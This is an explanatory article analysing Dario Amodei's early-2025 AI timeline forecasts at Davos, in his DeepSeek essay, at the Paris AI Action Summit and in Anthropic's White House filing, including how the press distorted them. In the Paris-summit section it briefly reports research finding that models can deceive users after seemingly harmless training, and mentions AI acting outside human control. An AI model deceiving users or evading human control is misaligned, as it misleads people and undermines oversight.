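# Dario Amodei's early-2025 AI timeline statements at Davos and the Paris AI Action Summit

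## What Amodei meant by powerful AI, and his forecasts before 2025

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models and studies the risks of such models. He trained as a physicist and biophysicist, then worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu and on language models at OpenAI. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

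At Davos in January 2025, Amodei told interviewers that AI would probably surpass almost all humans at almost everything within a few years. In February his company, Anthropic, gave dates for the arrival of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in its statement on the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris. That phrase and most of the reasoning behind the forecasts come from an essay and an interview from the autumn of 2024.

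### The definition

Amodei dislikes the usual term, AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do). He finds it imprecise and thinks it has collected too much hype and science fiction. His own term is "powerful AI", and the definition is in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. Most of the essay is about what such AI could do for medicine, poverty and politics in its first five to ten years, so he had to say what would start the clock. He had in mind a model probably similar in form to the language models of the day, with these properties:

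- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It can use every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, sound, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
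- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, which can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.
- It takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or slow software may hold it up.

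The "country" comes from multiplying the number of copies by their speed. A company that has trained one such model can run a million copies of it on the machines it already owns. At ten times human speed, those copies would in theory do the desk work of ten million people.

Of these properties, speed and the number of copies were much less speculative than intellect, skill and long unsupervised work, so the forecast depends mainly on the last three. Amodei noted that the models of 2024 could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. The number of copies depends mainly on hardware. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* records him saying in November 2024 that companies ran thousands or tens of thousands of copies of a model, and that within two to three years they would have room for millions, whether or not the models were powerful by then.

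The definition's wording is loose on two points. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to make the definition checkable but found it unclear whether a task of "weeks" means weeks for a human expert or weeks of the AI's own running time. At 100 times human speed, one week of running time is nearly two years of human work. It was also unclear whether "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" covers the variety of minds in a large organisation. If it does not, the AI could fill any single job and still need a lot of human help to run a whole laboratory. Amodei (2026) repeated the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

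Amodei did not think a country of geniuses would transform the world in days, because cells grow at their own pace, clinical trials take years, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. He thought recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping build better AI systems, which help build the next ones) would probably happen, but with a smaller effect than people imagine.

### The dates he gave in 2024

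In the essay's only sentence on timing, Amodei wrote that he thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer for various reasons. He gave no probability and no latest date. In the next sentence he put the question aside and assumed that powerful AI would arrive reasonably soon.

Anthropic later overstated the claim in this sentence, as Redwood Research pointed out. In a March 2025 blog post about its advice to the White House, the company cited the essay for the expectation that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

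Amodei gave his more specific estimate in the Fridman interview. He first said that he was not at all confident, and that people would crop out the caveats and repeat the years. He then said that anyone who eyeballs the rate at which AI abilities have been growing would think that "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". He called this method totally unscientific and said that he did not fully believe the straight-line extrapolation. He thought a mild delay was most likely, but did not know how long it would be. He also still saw some chance that powerful AI would not arrive within a hundred years, though he thought that chance was shrinking fast.

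Extrapolating the trend gave 2026 or 2027, but Amodei's best guess was somewhat later. The podcast's opening clip included the years and the remark about a hundred years, but left out "not at all confident", "totally unscientific" and the mild delay he expected.

### From scaling laws to a year

The argument starts from scaling laws, which are measured regularities by which AI models improve predictably with more computing power, data and model size. Amodei noticed the pattern informally at Baidu, where speech recognition got better every time he made the network larger or trained it longer on more data. The measurements for language came in 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.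 Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author. The team scored each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. When they used a given amount of computing power C in the best way, the loss L followed

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant that comes out of the fit. The exponent is small. Ten times the computing power takes about 11% off the loss, and the next 11% costs ten times as much again. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The ingredients also have to grow together. A model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data, or the returns diminish. Amodei compared this to a chemical reaction that stops when one reagent runs out.

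Steady progress therefore requires spending to multiply, and Amodei expected it to. He told Fridman that the leading companies were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion in 2024, would reach a few billion in 2025 and perhaps pass $10 billion in 2026, and wanted to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. Better chips and algorithms would make that money go further. A hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about a fifth, based on the 2020 exponent, but the formula can't tell us whether that is enough to take a model from the level of a good student to that of a Nobel Prize winner.

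For that step, Amodei relied on a different trend, the improvement in what models could do. Two years earlier they had been at the level of a high school student. They had since reached undergraduate level and were starting to reach PhD level. His most concrete figure was for SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, where the best score had risen from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months of 2024. If the trend continued for a few more years, the models would surpass the best human professionals.

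Amodei offered only what he called pure speculation about why predicting the next word should produce this kind of skill. He suggested that language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones. A small network learns grammar, a larger one writes sentences that make sense, and a still larger one writes coherent paragraphs. If the tail is smooth, the improvement is smooth too. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) later gave part of this idea some support in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They used two statistical properties of text to predict how fast loss falls with more data. One was how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows. Their predictions closely matched measurements on models trained from scratch. This work explains how loss falls, but not why models progressed from high school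 to PhD level.

The remaining assumption is that nothing stops the trend. Amodei based it on his own experience. Critics had said that models would master syntax but not meaning, or sentences but not paragraphs, and each time researchers found a way around the obstacle or more scale removed it. He called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them without being certain. Past success with such obstacles is decent evidence about similar ones, but weaker evidence about a kind nobody has met yet.

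### Where the inference could fail

Data was the first limit Amodei named to Fridman. The internet might yield hundreds of trillions of words, but much of that text is repetitive or written only to rank well in search engines. He expected synthetic data, which models generate themselves, to fill the gap, and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that went from no ability at Go to above human level by playing against itself. Go is a somewhat favorable example because its rules determine who has won. Amodei made a related point when he said programming would advance especially fast because a model can run its own code and see the result, which it cannot do in biology. The method should work best where results are easy to check, but the definition of powerful AI also includes writing novels and doing biology, where checking is harder.

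Computing power could fall short too. Companies might fail to build the planned $100 billion clusters, or a conflict over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips. Even if built, the clusters might be too small, and developers would then need more scale or more efficient methods.

In 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei also described a problem with the training objective. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it mostly for getting common things right. The few tokens that decide whether a difficult program works are rare, and their signal could be lost among the rest. He said this would be his explanation if a much larger model turned out no better than its predecessor. The remedy would be reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for reaching a goal. He expected that to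 be slower because somebody has to design the rewards.

The weakest link is probably the one between loss and particular skills. Amodei acknowledged this in the same interview, saying that average loss is predictable, sometimes to several significant figures, but that it is very hard to predict when a model will learn arithmetic or coding. He compared this to the difference between climate averages and the weather on one day. In his defence, a sudden jump can hide gradual progress, because the probability a model assigns to the correct sum may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it answers correctly.

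Later studies support this worry. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a linear scaling law only 39% of the time. The law fitted the other 61% poorly, but that does not mean they stopped improving. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, describe some tasks on which performance plateaus with scale and others on which it gets worse. The same team trained a neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from earlier results, and its average error was about 2 percentage points, so irregular progress can still be predictable.

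*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss does track ability, even across different model designs, as long as the training data stays the same. Companies looking for ways around a data shortage are changing their training data, which matters when extrapolating from one generation of models to the next. All of this research concerns the first stage of training, in which models learn from large amounts of text. Amodei was also counting on later stages and on the new reasoning models, where he said Anthropic had measured similar scaling laws.

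One weakness of his scale from high school to PhD is that a model can be at PhD level in one subject without being at any particular level overall. He had described this unevenness a year earlier, in 2023, when he told Patel that models do not reach the human range on every task at the same time. They were already close to superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, he said, but still made dumb mistakes in simple proofs.

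### Two different thresholds

In that 2023 interview, Amodei also forecast something much more modest than powerful AI. He thought that within two or three years a model might come across as a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. Patel later considered this basically accurate, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. But Amodei had warned that such a model might be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. He argued that a model better than the average person at every task is of limited use to a research laboratory, which needs one good enough to speed up the thousand best experts.

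The two phrases of early 2025 differ in a similar way. If "better than almost all humans" leaves out one person in a thousand, that is about eight million people worldwide, including the leading specialists in every field, so a model could meet this standard and still trail every Nobel Prize winner. A single slow copy whose work a person checks every hour could also meet it, because the phrase sets no requirement for numbers, speed or independence. A "country of geniuses" requires many fast copies that work independently and match the leading specialists.

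"Almost everything", on the other hand, is the broader standard. Read literally, it includes nursing, plumbing and cooking, whereas powerful AI has no body and only has to control machines that already exist. Powerful AI must also beat Nobel Prize winners in "most relevant fields", not all of them. But Amodei leaves less room for gaps than "most" suggests, because he also wants the model to outdo the most capable humans at anything a person can do remotely. So for work at a computer, powerful AI is the harder threshold in nearly every respect.

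On Redwood Research's reading, powerful AI could advance AI research without human help, do the remote scientific work of any one company in most fields, and handle the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. A model that was only better than almost all humans at almost everything might well handle those jobs, given enough copies and some supervision, but it might not manage the research, because progress there depends on the few people it has not yet surpassed.

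## The Davos interviews of January 2025

Amodei spoke about the future of AI at least four times in Davos, Switzerland, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2025. On 20 January he was the keynote speaker at a TIME magazine dinner. The next day Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal interviewed him for about half an hour at Journal House, the newspaper's venue. Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him for CNBC's business programme "Squawk Box", and that interview takes up most of the 13-minute *Squawk Pod Reports from Davos* (2025). On 23 January he joined a panel at the Forum itself.

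### Two to three years

Amodei made two statements about timing to Stern. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* quoted one, in which he was "relatively confident" that the next two or three years would bring models that assist people at work but gradually become better than them at almost everything. In the other, he discussed when AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything, and said "I don't know if it'll be 2027". He thought it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". He expected AI to beat all humans at everything, "even robotics", eventually, but gave no date. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans"* printed this second answer in full.

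On CNBC he again gave two to three years, according to *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers. He seems to have applied that range to a "country of geniuses", a harder threshold than the one he gave Stern. He also expressed more confidence than ever before. A summary's wording is weak evidence of exactly what he said, but he gave the Journal the same range, with a caveat about the year.

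Two to three years from 21 January 2025 is January 2027 to January 2028. That is later than the "2026 or 2027" that people often attribute to Davos. He had given those years to Lex Fridman in November by extrapolating the trend, and he repeated them in Davos on the Forum's panel. Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025) reports him predicting that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". The years are outside the quotation marks, so the report may have omitted a qualifier such as "probably" or "my guess".

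The two windows close within a few weeks of each other, but only the panel statement clearly includes 2026. Taken at face value, "two or three years" means 2027 at the earliest. Amodei may not have noticed any difference, because "over the next two or three years" is approximate and can also mean any time up to the end of that period. If models get better "gradually", there may also be no single day on which they pass the threshold. His caveat to Stern has no latest date, so a delay to 2029 would have been awkward for him but would not clearly have contradicted him.

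### Why he had become more confident

Amodei said that since entering the field he had guessed that AI would surpass almost all humans in the 2020s, perhaps mid-decade, and had always added that he might be wrong. He said he had been very uncertain until three to six months before the interview, and that his uncertainty remained but was "greatly reduced". The three-to-six-month figure comes from Longport's *Claude founder* (2025), an English translation of a Chinese article that mixes the two interviews, so the translation is reliable for the gist but not the wording.

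Three to six months earlier was roughly late July to late October 2024. OpenAI previewed o1, its first "reasoning model", in September, and in October Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Either could have changed his mind, but that is a guess. According to Weights & Biases, he referred on CNBC only to recent advances at Anthropic and across the field. He also repeated his argument about past obstacles, comparing progress to a river that flows around stones.

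By Amodei's own account, his uncertainty had shrunk by October at the latest, yet in November he told Fridman that he was not at all confident. Perhaps he was unsure of the exact years in November and surer of the broader claim in January, or perhaps his confidence was still growing. The format may also have mattered, because a podcast of several hours allows more time to discuss doubts than a short television interview.

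He had also come to see reasoning models as part of the trend he was extrapolating. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which uses extra computing power at the time of use ("test-time compute"). Amodei told Stern that this ability was "more like an emergent property" of training with reinforcement learning, though many people treated it as a new kind of AI. In his view, reasoning lay on a spectrum, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model at the time, already reflected on its own thinking in some cases. He expected a new model with stronger reasoning within six months.

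In 2023, Amodei worried that training models to predict the next word might stop producing useful skill. He had expected reinforcement learning, his remedy, to be slow. If more reinforcement learning was now producing models that reason, one of the main ways the forecast could fail had become less likely. It was still unclear how well this would work for tasks whose results are hard to check.

Amodei also objected to the word AGI. On CNBC he called it a "marketing term" and said it had never had a clear definition for him. At the dinner, TIME reported, he again preferred "powerful AI". He went on to say, however, that AI would at some point be better than almost all humans at nearly all tasks, which is close to what most people mean by AGI. He had published a definition to go with his own phrase, "country of geniuses".

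### Work, self-worth and a century of science

Amodei was fairly reassuring about jobs in the short term, which ITC.ua (2025) gives as one to three years. If a machine does 90% of a job, he argued, the person can spend all their time on the other 10% and do ten times as much of it. Because the machine keeps pace with the rest, total output rises tenfold. A machine that does 99% of the job likewise multiplies output by a hundred. The argument breaks down at 100%, because there is nothing left for the person to do. It also assumes that somebody wants to buy ten times as much of the product. Amodei thought AI would become better than people at almost everything in about the same one to three years, so his reassurance applied only until about the time he expected that to happen.

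Amodei raised questions about the period after that but had no plan for it. He said that people now get both their share of what the economy produces and their sense of self-worth from working. Once AI invalidates that idea, he said, "we're all going to have to sit down and figure it out". He thought gatherings like Davos would have to discuss how to organise the economy and how people find meaning.

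At the TIME dinner, he put John D. Rockefeller's fortune in the late 19th century at about 1.5% of American GDP and said that Elon Musk's was reaching the same level. He feared that without intervention, AI could make this concentration five or ten times more extreme. Five to ten times the 1.5% share would be a single fortune worth 7.5 to 15% of GDP.

Amodei's most hopeful claim of the week was that AI could achieve a century of scientific progress in 5 or 10 years, as the World Economic Forum (2025) paraphrased it. He probably made it on the 23 January panel, where, according to Digital Watch, he explained how AI might speed up biology. He was not part of the Forum's session on AGI the day before. The claim implies that science would move 10 to 20 times faster, which is at the low end of the 10 to 100 times human speed at which he thought powerful AI would think. His reason for the gap was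 what he called "marginal returns to intelligence" on the panel, meaning how much extra intelligence helps when other things, such as slow experiments, also limit progress.

In his 2024 essay, the 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. If it arrived between January 2027 and January 2028, the century of progress would be complete between 2032 and 2038. Counting from the day of the panel would give dates two or three years too early.

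### How the press dated the forecast

Amodei had told Fridman that people would crop out his caveats and repeat the years, and some coverage of the Journal interview did this. BGR's *Anthropic CEO Says Claude May Match Some Of ChatGPT's Key Features* stated that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2027, and left out the caveat. ITdaily's *Anthropic CEO* ran the headline "AI smarter than humans as of 2027" above a condensed quotation. The quotation included his doubt that it would take much longer than 2027 but omitted the sentence in which he called a longer wait plausible.

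Windows Central published two versions of the story. One had "within 3 years" in the headline and Amodei's full answer below. The other had "by 2027" in the headline, and its text gave "by next year" as the date for AI smarter than all humans. The quotation in that version supports neither date. Amodei said he did not know whether it would be 2027, and that AI that beats all humans would come at some unspecified later time.

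"By 2027" is also ambiguous. If it means before 2027 begins, it is earlier than even the short end of two to three years.

Other outlets kept closer to what he said. The Journal wrote in its video description, which the American school Choate (2025) reposted, that AI "could" reach human-level intelligence "within just a few years". The Decoder left the date out of its headline and quoted "relatively confident" in the text. A month later The Express Tribune (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that AI "could" surpass people within two to three years, and quoted his caveat about 2027. TweakTown's *AI could surpass 'almost all humans at almost everything'* gives the date as "in just 3 years", the long end of his range, but then states that AI "will" surpass people "in everything we can do", which changes both the scope and the certainty of the claim. The headlines are therefore poor evidence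 of what Amodei predicted, though most of these outlets printed enough of his answer for readers of the full articles to correct them.

### The commercial interest

Anthropic was raising money that month. According to the newsletter MoneyLion (2025), its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $1 billion in December 2024, ten times the figure a year earlier. The company was in advanced talks to raise $2 billion at a $60 billion valuation, and Amazon, its largest investor, had already put in $8 billion. Investors pay sixty times revenue only if they expect enormous growth, and software that can do almost any job would bring that growth.

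Amodei also had products to promote. In the interview where he gave the forecast, he told Stern about web access for Claude and about "virtual collaborators" that would write and test code, message colleagues and check in now and then. He suspected, but did not promise, that a very strong version would come in 2025. On CNBC he said that Anthropic would soon be using hundreds of thousands of chips. He added that the need for so much computing power would keep the number of serious competitors small, a prospect that would appeal to investors.

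Critics pressed the point later in the year. In March Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, put to Amodei the cynic's view that it was all marketing. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also questioned Amodei's motives, in a dispute about regulation that Fortune (2025) covered in August. Huang's complaint was about who should build AI and under what rules, not about dates. He also had an interest in the dispute, since Amodei wanted to restrict exports of the chips that Nvidia sells. Money got little attention at Davos itself. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025) lists the risk of the AI investment bubble bursting among the topics missing from the Forum's discussions.

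Amodei answered that he spoke out because he believed the forecast. He told CMSWire that as powerful systems came closer, he had wanted to say so "more forcefully, more publicly". He also kept saying that he might be wrong, and in a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he put the chance that progress would stall at 20 to 25%. His expectations also predated Anthropic, going back to his work at Baidu and OpenAI.

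A short forecast could also strengthen Amodei's case for export controls against China, which matter more if powerful AI is two years away than if it is twenty. He told Stern that the controls were "absolutely existential". Without a lead, he argued, an American company could not slow down for even three months to make its models safer, because China would get there first.

Amodei's warnings may help sell Anthropic's products, since Fortune (2026) reported that the company's focus on safety helps it win business customers. This weakens the common defence that a salesman would not warn people about his own product.

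The forecasts of other AI leaders fit the charge fairly well. ITC.ua listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as expecting AI to surpass humans as early as 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Meta expected it later. Altman, Musk and Amodei, who gave the earliest dates, ran companies that needed outside investors, while Hassabis and LeCun worked for firms that could pay for AI research out of advertising profits. But this is a sample of five, and the causation could run the other way, because people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to start a company and raise billions.

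Amodei's stake in his forecast is a reason to trust his word less, but that matters only where the forecast depends on his word. In January 2025, people outside Anthropic could check the scaling laws and the scores on coding tests, but not the company's internal advances, which he gave as part of the reason for his new confidence. His stake doesn't make the forecast false, and investors who believe it may even help it come true by paying for the computers.

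## The Paris summit statement of February 2025

On 29 January 2025, eight days after his interview with Joanna Stern at Davos, Amodei repeated his forecast in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model roughly on a par with OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's share price had dropped by about 17%. Amodei argued that American limits on chip sales to China had become more important, though they might seem pointless if a Chinese company could build such a model despite them. As part of this argument, he wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

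That was firmer than his answer to Stern, when he said he did not know if it would be 2027. How much firmer depends on whether "most likely" meant a chance above 50% or only a higher chance than any other two-year period, which could be 35%, for example. Amodei did not specify, and he gave no latest date. He also treated two thresholds as one. A few lines later he called the same systems "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", which is a harder standard by his own definition.

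### The argument for chip controls

Amodei first had to show that DeepSeek's low costs were consistent with his AI timeline. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, came out most of a year after its American counterparts, so it should have cost three to four times less. He also judged it about a factor of two worse, which brings the expected saving to roughly eightfold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 to 50 million, an eighth is about $4 to 6 million, and DeepSeek reported $6 million. V3's cost was therefore roughly on the trend he had already built into his forecast.

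Amodei did not expect cheaper training to reduce the demand for chips, because companies put every saving into a smarter model. He also expected fast progress because developers had barely begun to spend money on reinforcement learning, a second stage of training. Increasing spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million was still enough for huge gains.

The AI he had in mind would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten or a hundred billion. Well-enforced controls could therefore keep China short of chips in 2026–2027, in which case only the United States and its allies would have such models. Without controls, China would have them too, and he feared it would direct more of its talent and money to military uses. Since AI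 can help build better AI, even a temporary lead might become lasting.

The near date supports the argument because Amodei claimed only that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon". The title of a commentary from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, states the converse: *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls*.

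A near date can also weaken the argument. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a post also titled *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that if such models appear in 2026–2027, China and several others will by default be able to steal the first ones almost immediately. He added that, on a charitable reading, the thieves would lack the chips to run enough copies to compete. That is a decent reply, since a "country" needs many copies, but it gives up the claim that only the United States and its allies would have the models. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected instead that Amodei offered a choice between American and Chinese dominance and ignored the option of keeping AI out of weapons. It noted that American companies were already selling AI to their own military.

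### The summit and its declaration

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Britain had started this series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 to deal with extreme risks from the most advanced models. France made safety one of five themes, alongside AI for the public good, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance, and it also wanted investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and that the European Commission's president followed with a €200 billion fund. Meanwhile, companies and researchers presented their safety work at hotels around the city.

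About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration supporting AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as Davies (2025) reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. Negotiators had largely settled the text beforehand. The Council of the European Union circulated the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to national delegations on 7 February.

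The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about the harder questions of national security. The American government gave no specific reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports wide speculation that the Americans disliked the language on diversity and inclusion.

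### Three demands

Anthropic published its response as the summit ended. The press attributed it to Amodei, though the text uses "we" throughout. The company thanked the French hosts but called the meeting a "missed opportunity". It predicted that "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)", AI would be like a new state of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage. It also named three subjects it wanted at the top of the next summit's agenda.

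One of the statement's demands was that democracies must lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use it for military dominance. Anthropic wanted governments to give far more attention to the AI supply chain, including chips and the machines that make them. Amodei explained the thinking in a ChinaTalk interview the same month, where he asked how a new country of ten million Nobel Prize winners would affect national power. Of the statement's demands, this one depends most on how soon powerful AI arrives. If it were fifteen years away, export controls might even help China build good chips by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers their customers. There would still be some case for the controls because AI already has military uses, but it would be much weaker.

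Anthropic also asked governments to take security more seriously. It was worried about people using AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and about AI systems that act outside human control. More than 16 companies had committed to safety plans. Anthropic wanted governments to enforce transparency about these plans and to help measure dangerous AI abilities, with outside evaluators taking part.

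Most of this would hold even if the date were wrong, because much of the evidence came from existing models. Anthropic's own research had found that models can deceive users even after seemingly harmless training. In a March filing to the White House, Anthropic (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even openly malicious ones. The voluntary plans also varied in quality. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed several of them in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thought Microsoft's was better than expected but noted that xAI had marked every page of its plan "DRAFT". The date does affect how long governments can wait to check such plans and how much harm a poor one would do.

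Anthropic's last demand was about work. It wrote that a country of geniuses could bring the largest change to the labour market in history, and that governments should start by measuring what AI was already doing. That week the company had released its own attempt, the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people use Claude for and whether Claude assists them or does the task for them. Such figures are useful whenever powerful AI arrives, and might be more useful if it arrives later, because statisticians need years of data from before a change to detect it. The case for policies to share the gains depends more on powerful AI arriving, but Anthropic asked for those policies only "eventually".

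A reader who rejected the dates could therefore accept transparency and measurement and still oppose the chip controls.

### What the forecast commits Anthropic to

Anthropic attached no numbers to "possibly" or "almost certainly". Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the first means a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and the second a 95% chance by the end of 2030. Then

95% − 30% = 65%

is the chance of arrival in 2028–2030, and 5% remains for later or never. On these numbers, arrival by 2027, the part that made headlines, is less than half as likely as arrival in the three years after it.

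If 2027 ends without a country of geniuses, a forecaster with these numbers has no reason to be surprised, because they gave that outcome a 70% chance. Their probability of arrival by the end of 2030 then falls from 95% to 65/70, or about 93%.

Whether to keep trusting the forecaster depends on the alternative view. A sceptic might have given arrival by the end of 2027 a 5% chance, and so non-arrival 95%. Non-arrival is then 95/70, or about 1.4, times as probable on the sceptic's view as on Anthropic's. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely to be right would, after non-arrival, give the sceptic's a 58% chance.

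If the predicted AI does not arrive in 2026–2027, that will count more against the January essay than against the Paris statement. If "most likely" meant 60%, Amodei left only 40% for non-arrival. The sceptic gave it 95%, so the ratio is 95/40, or about 2.4, and the same person would give the sceptic 70%. If Amodei meant only that 2026–2027 was the most likely pair of years, at 35%, non-arrival would count only slightly more against the essay than against the Paris statement.

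The main test of the statement comes at the end of 2030. If the sceptic had given an 80% chance that the predicted AI would not arrive by then, compared with Anthropic's 5%, its failure to arrive would favour the sceptic by 16 to 1. The early part of the forecast is hard to refute, but it is still useful to a government, because a 30% chance of something this large within three years would be ample reason to prepare.

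### The submission to the White House

Anthropic gave its dates again in recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It sent the recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on 6 March and summarised them in a blog post. The two documents are worded differently.

| Document | Early date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Essay on DeepSeek, January | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | none |
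| Paris statement, February | "possibly by 2026 or 2027" | "almost certainly no later than 2030" |
| OSTP filing, March | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | "during this Administration" |
| Blog post on the filing, March | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | early 2027 |

The blog post presented an earliest date as an expected one and excluded most of 2027 from the window. It also attributed this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which had included the caveat that the technology could take much longer. The Decoder had kept that caveat in its headline the previous October, *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible, but says it could take much longer*. In the filing, Anthropic only referred readers to the essay for a fuller discussion. The stronger version then spread because the newsletter Transformer quoted "will emerge" in *What AI companies want from Trump*,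 its summary of the submissions.

The filing isn't consistently cautious, however. Near the top, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends on 20 January 2029. A month earlier, 2030 was the only deadline it had called almost certain. If the 65% in the example is spread evenly over 2028–2030, the chance of arrival before Trump leaves office is about 53%, which hardly justifies "will". Anthropic may have become more confident, and the blog post cited its new Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code as further evidence. But a president's term is also a natural deadline to use when writing to that president's staff.

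The definition had also become easier to meet, because both documents list four properties of powerful AI and leave out its speed and the millions of copies. The filing still compares powerful AI to a country of geniuses.

Much of Anthropic's advice to the government matched the Paris demands, including tests for dangerous abilities, tighter chip controls and better economic statistics. Anthropic also newly urged the government to aim for 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, when it projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts. When the Action Plan came out in July, Anthropic welcomed much of it in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* but still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards.

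### How the press reported the dates

VentureBeat's report on the Paris statement, which survives as a repost in Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns: AI will match 'country of geniuses' by 2026*, omitted "possibly", 2027 and 2030 from its headline. The text included 2027 but said AI would reach this level "within two years". The Belgian professor Vincent Ginis went further in an opinion piece for De Standaard, writing that Amodei predicted superintelligence "by 2027 at the latest", which turned the early end of the window into its limit. BGR similarly changed the January essay's prediction, writing that AGI "will happen in 2026-2027".

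Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary repeated both of the statement's dates, "as early as 2026" and "almost certainly" by 2030, but applied them to a higher standard, AI better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He had written on social media that AI chiefs were calling AGI "likely" in 2026–27. That overstates the Paris statement but is close to Amodei's essay, so some of the confusion came from Amodei's changes in wording. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges* covered only the policy but presented the statement as criticism of Europe's plans, although Anthropic had not mentioned the EU.

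### Agreement and dissent

Many people agreed that the Paris summit was a missed opportunity, but for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought it had missed the chance to face major risks that could arise soon. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Davies that the declaration ignored security threats and that countries had declined to sign because of this weakness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called its silence on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Mowshowitz found Amodei's phrase "missed opportunity" too mild because he believed governments had begun to dismantle the cooperation they already had.

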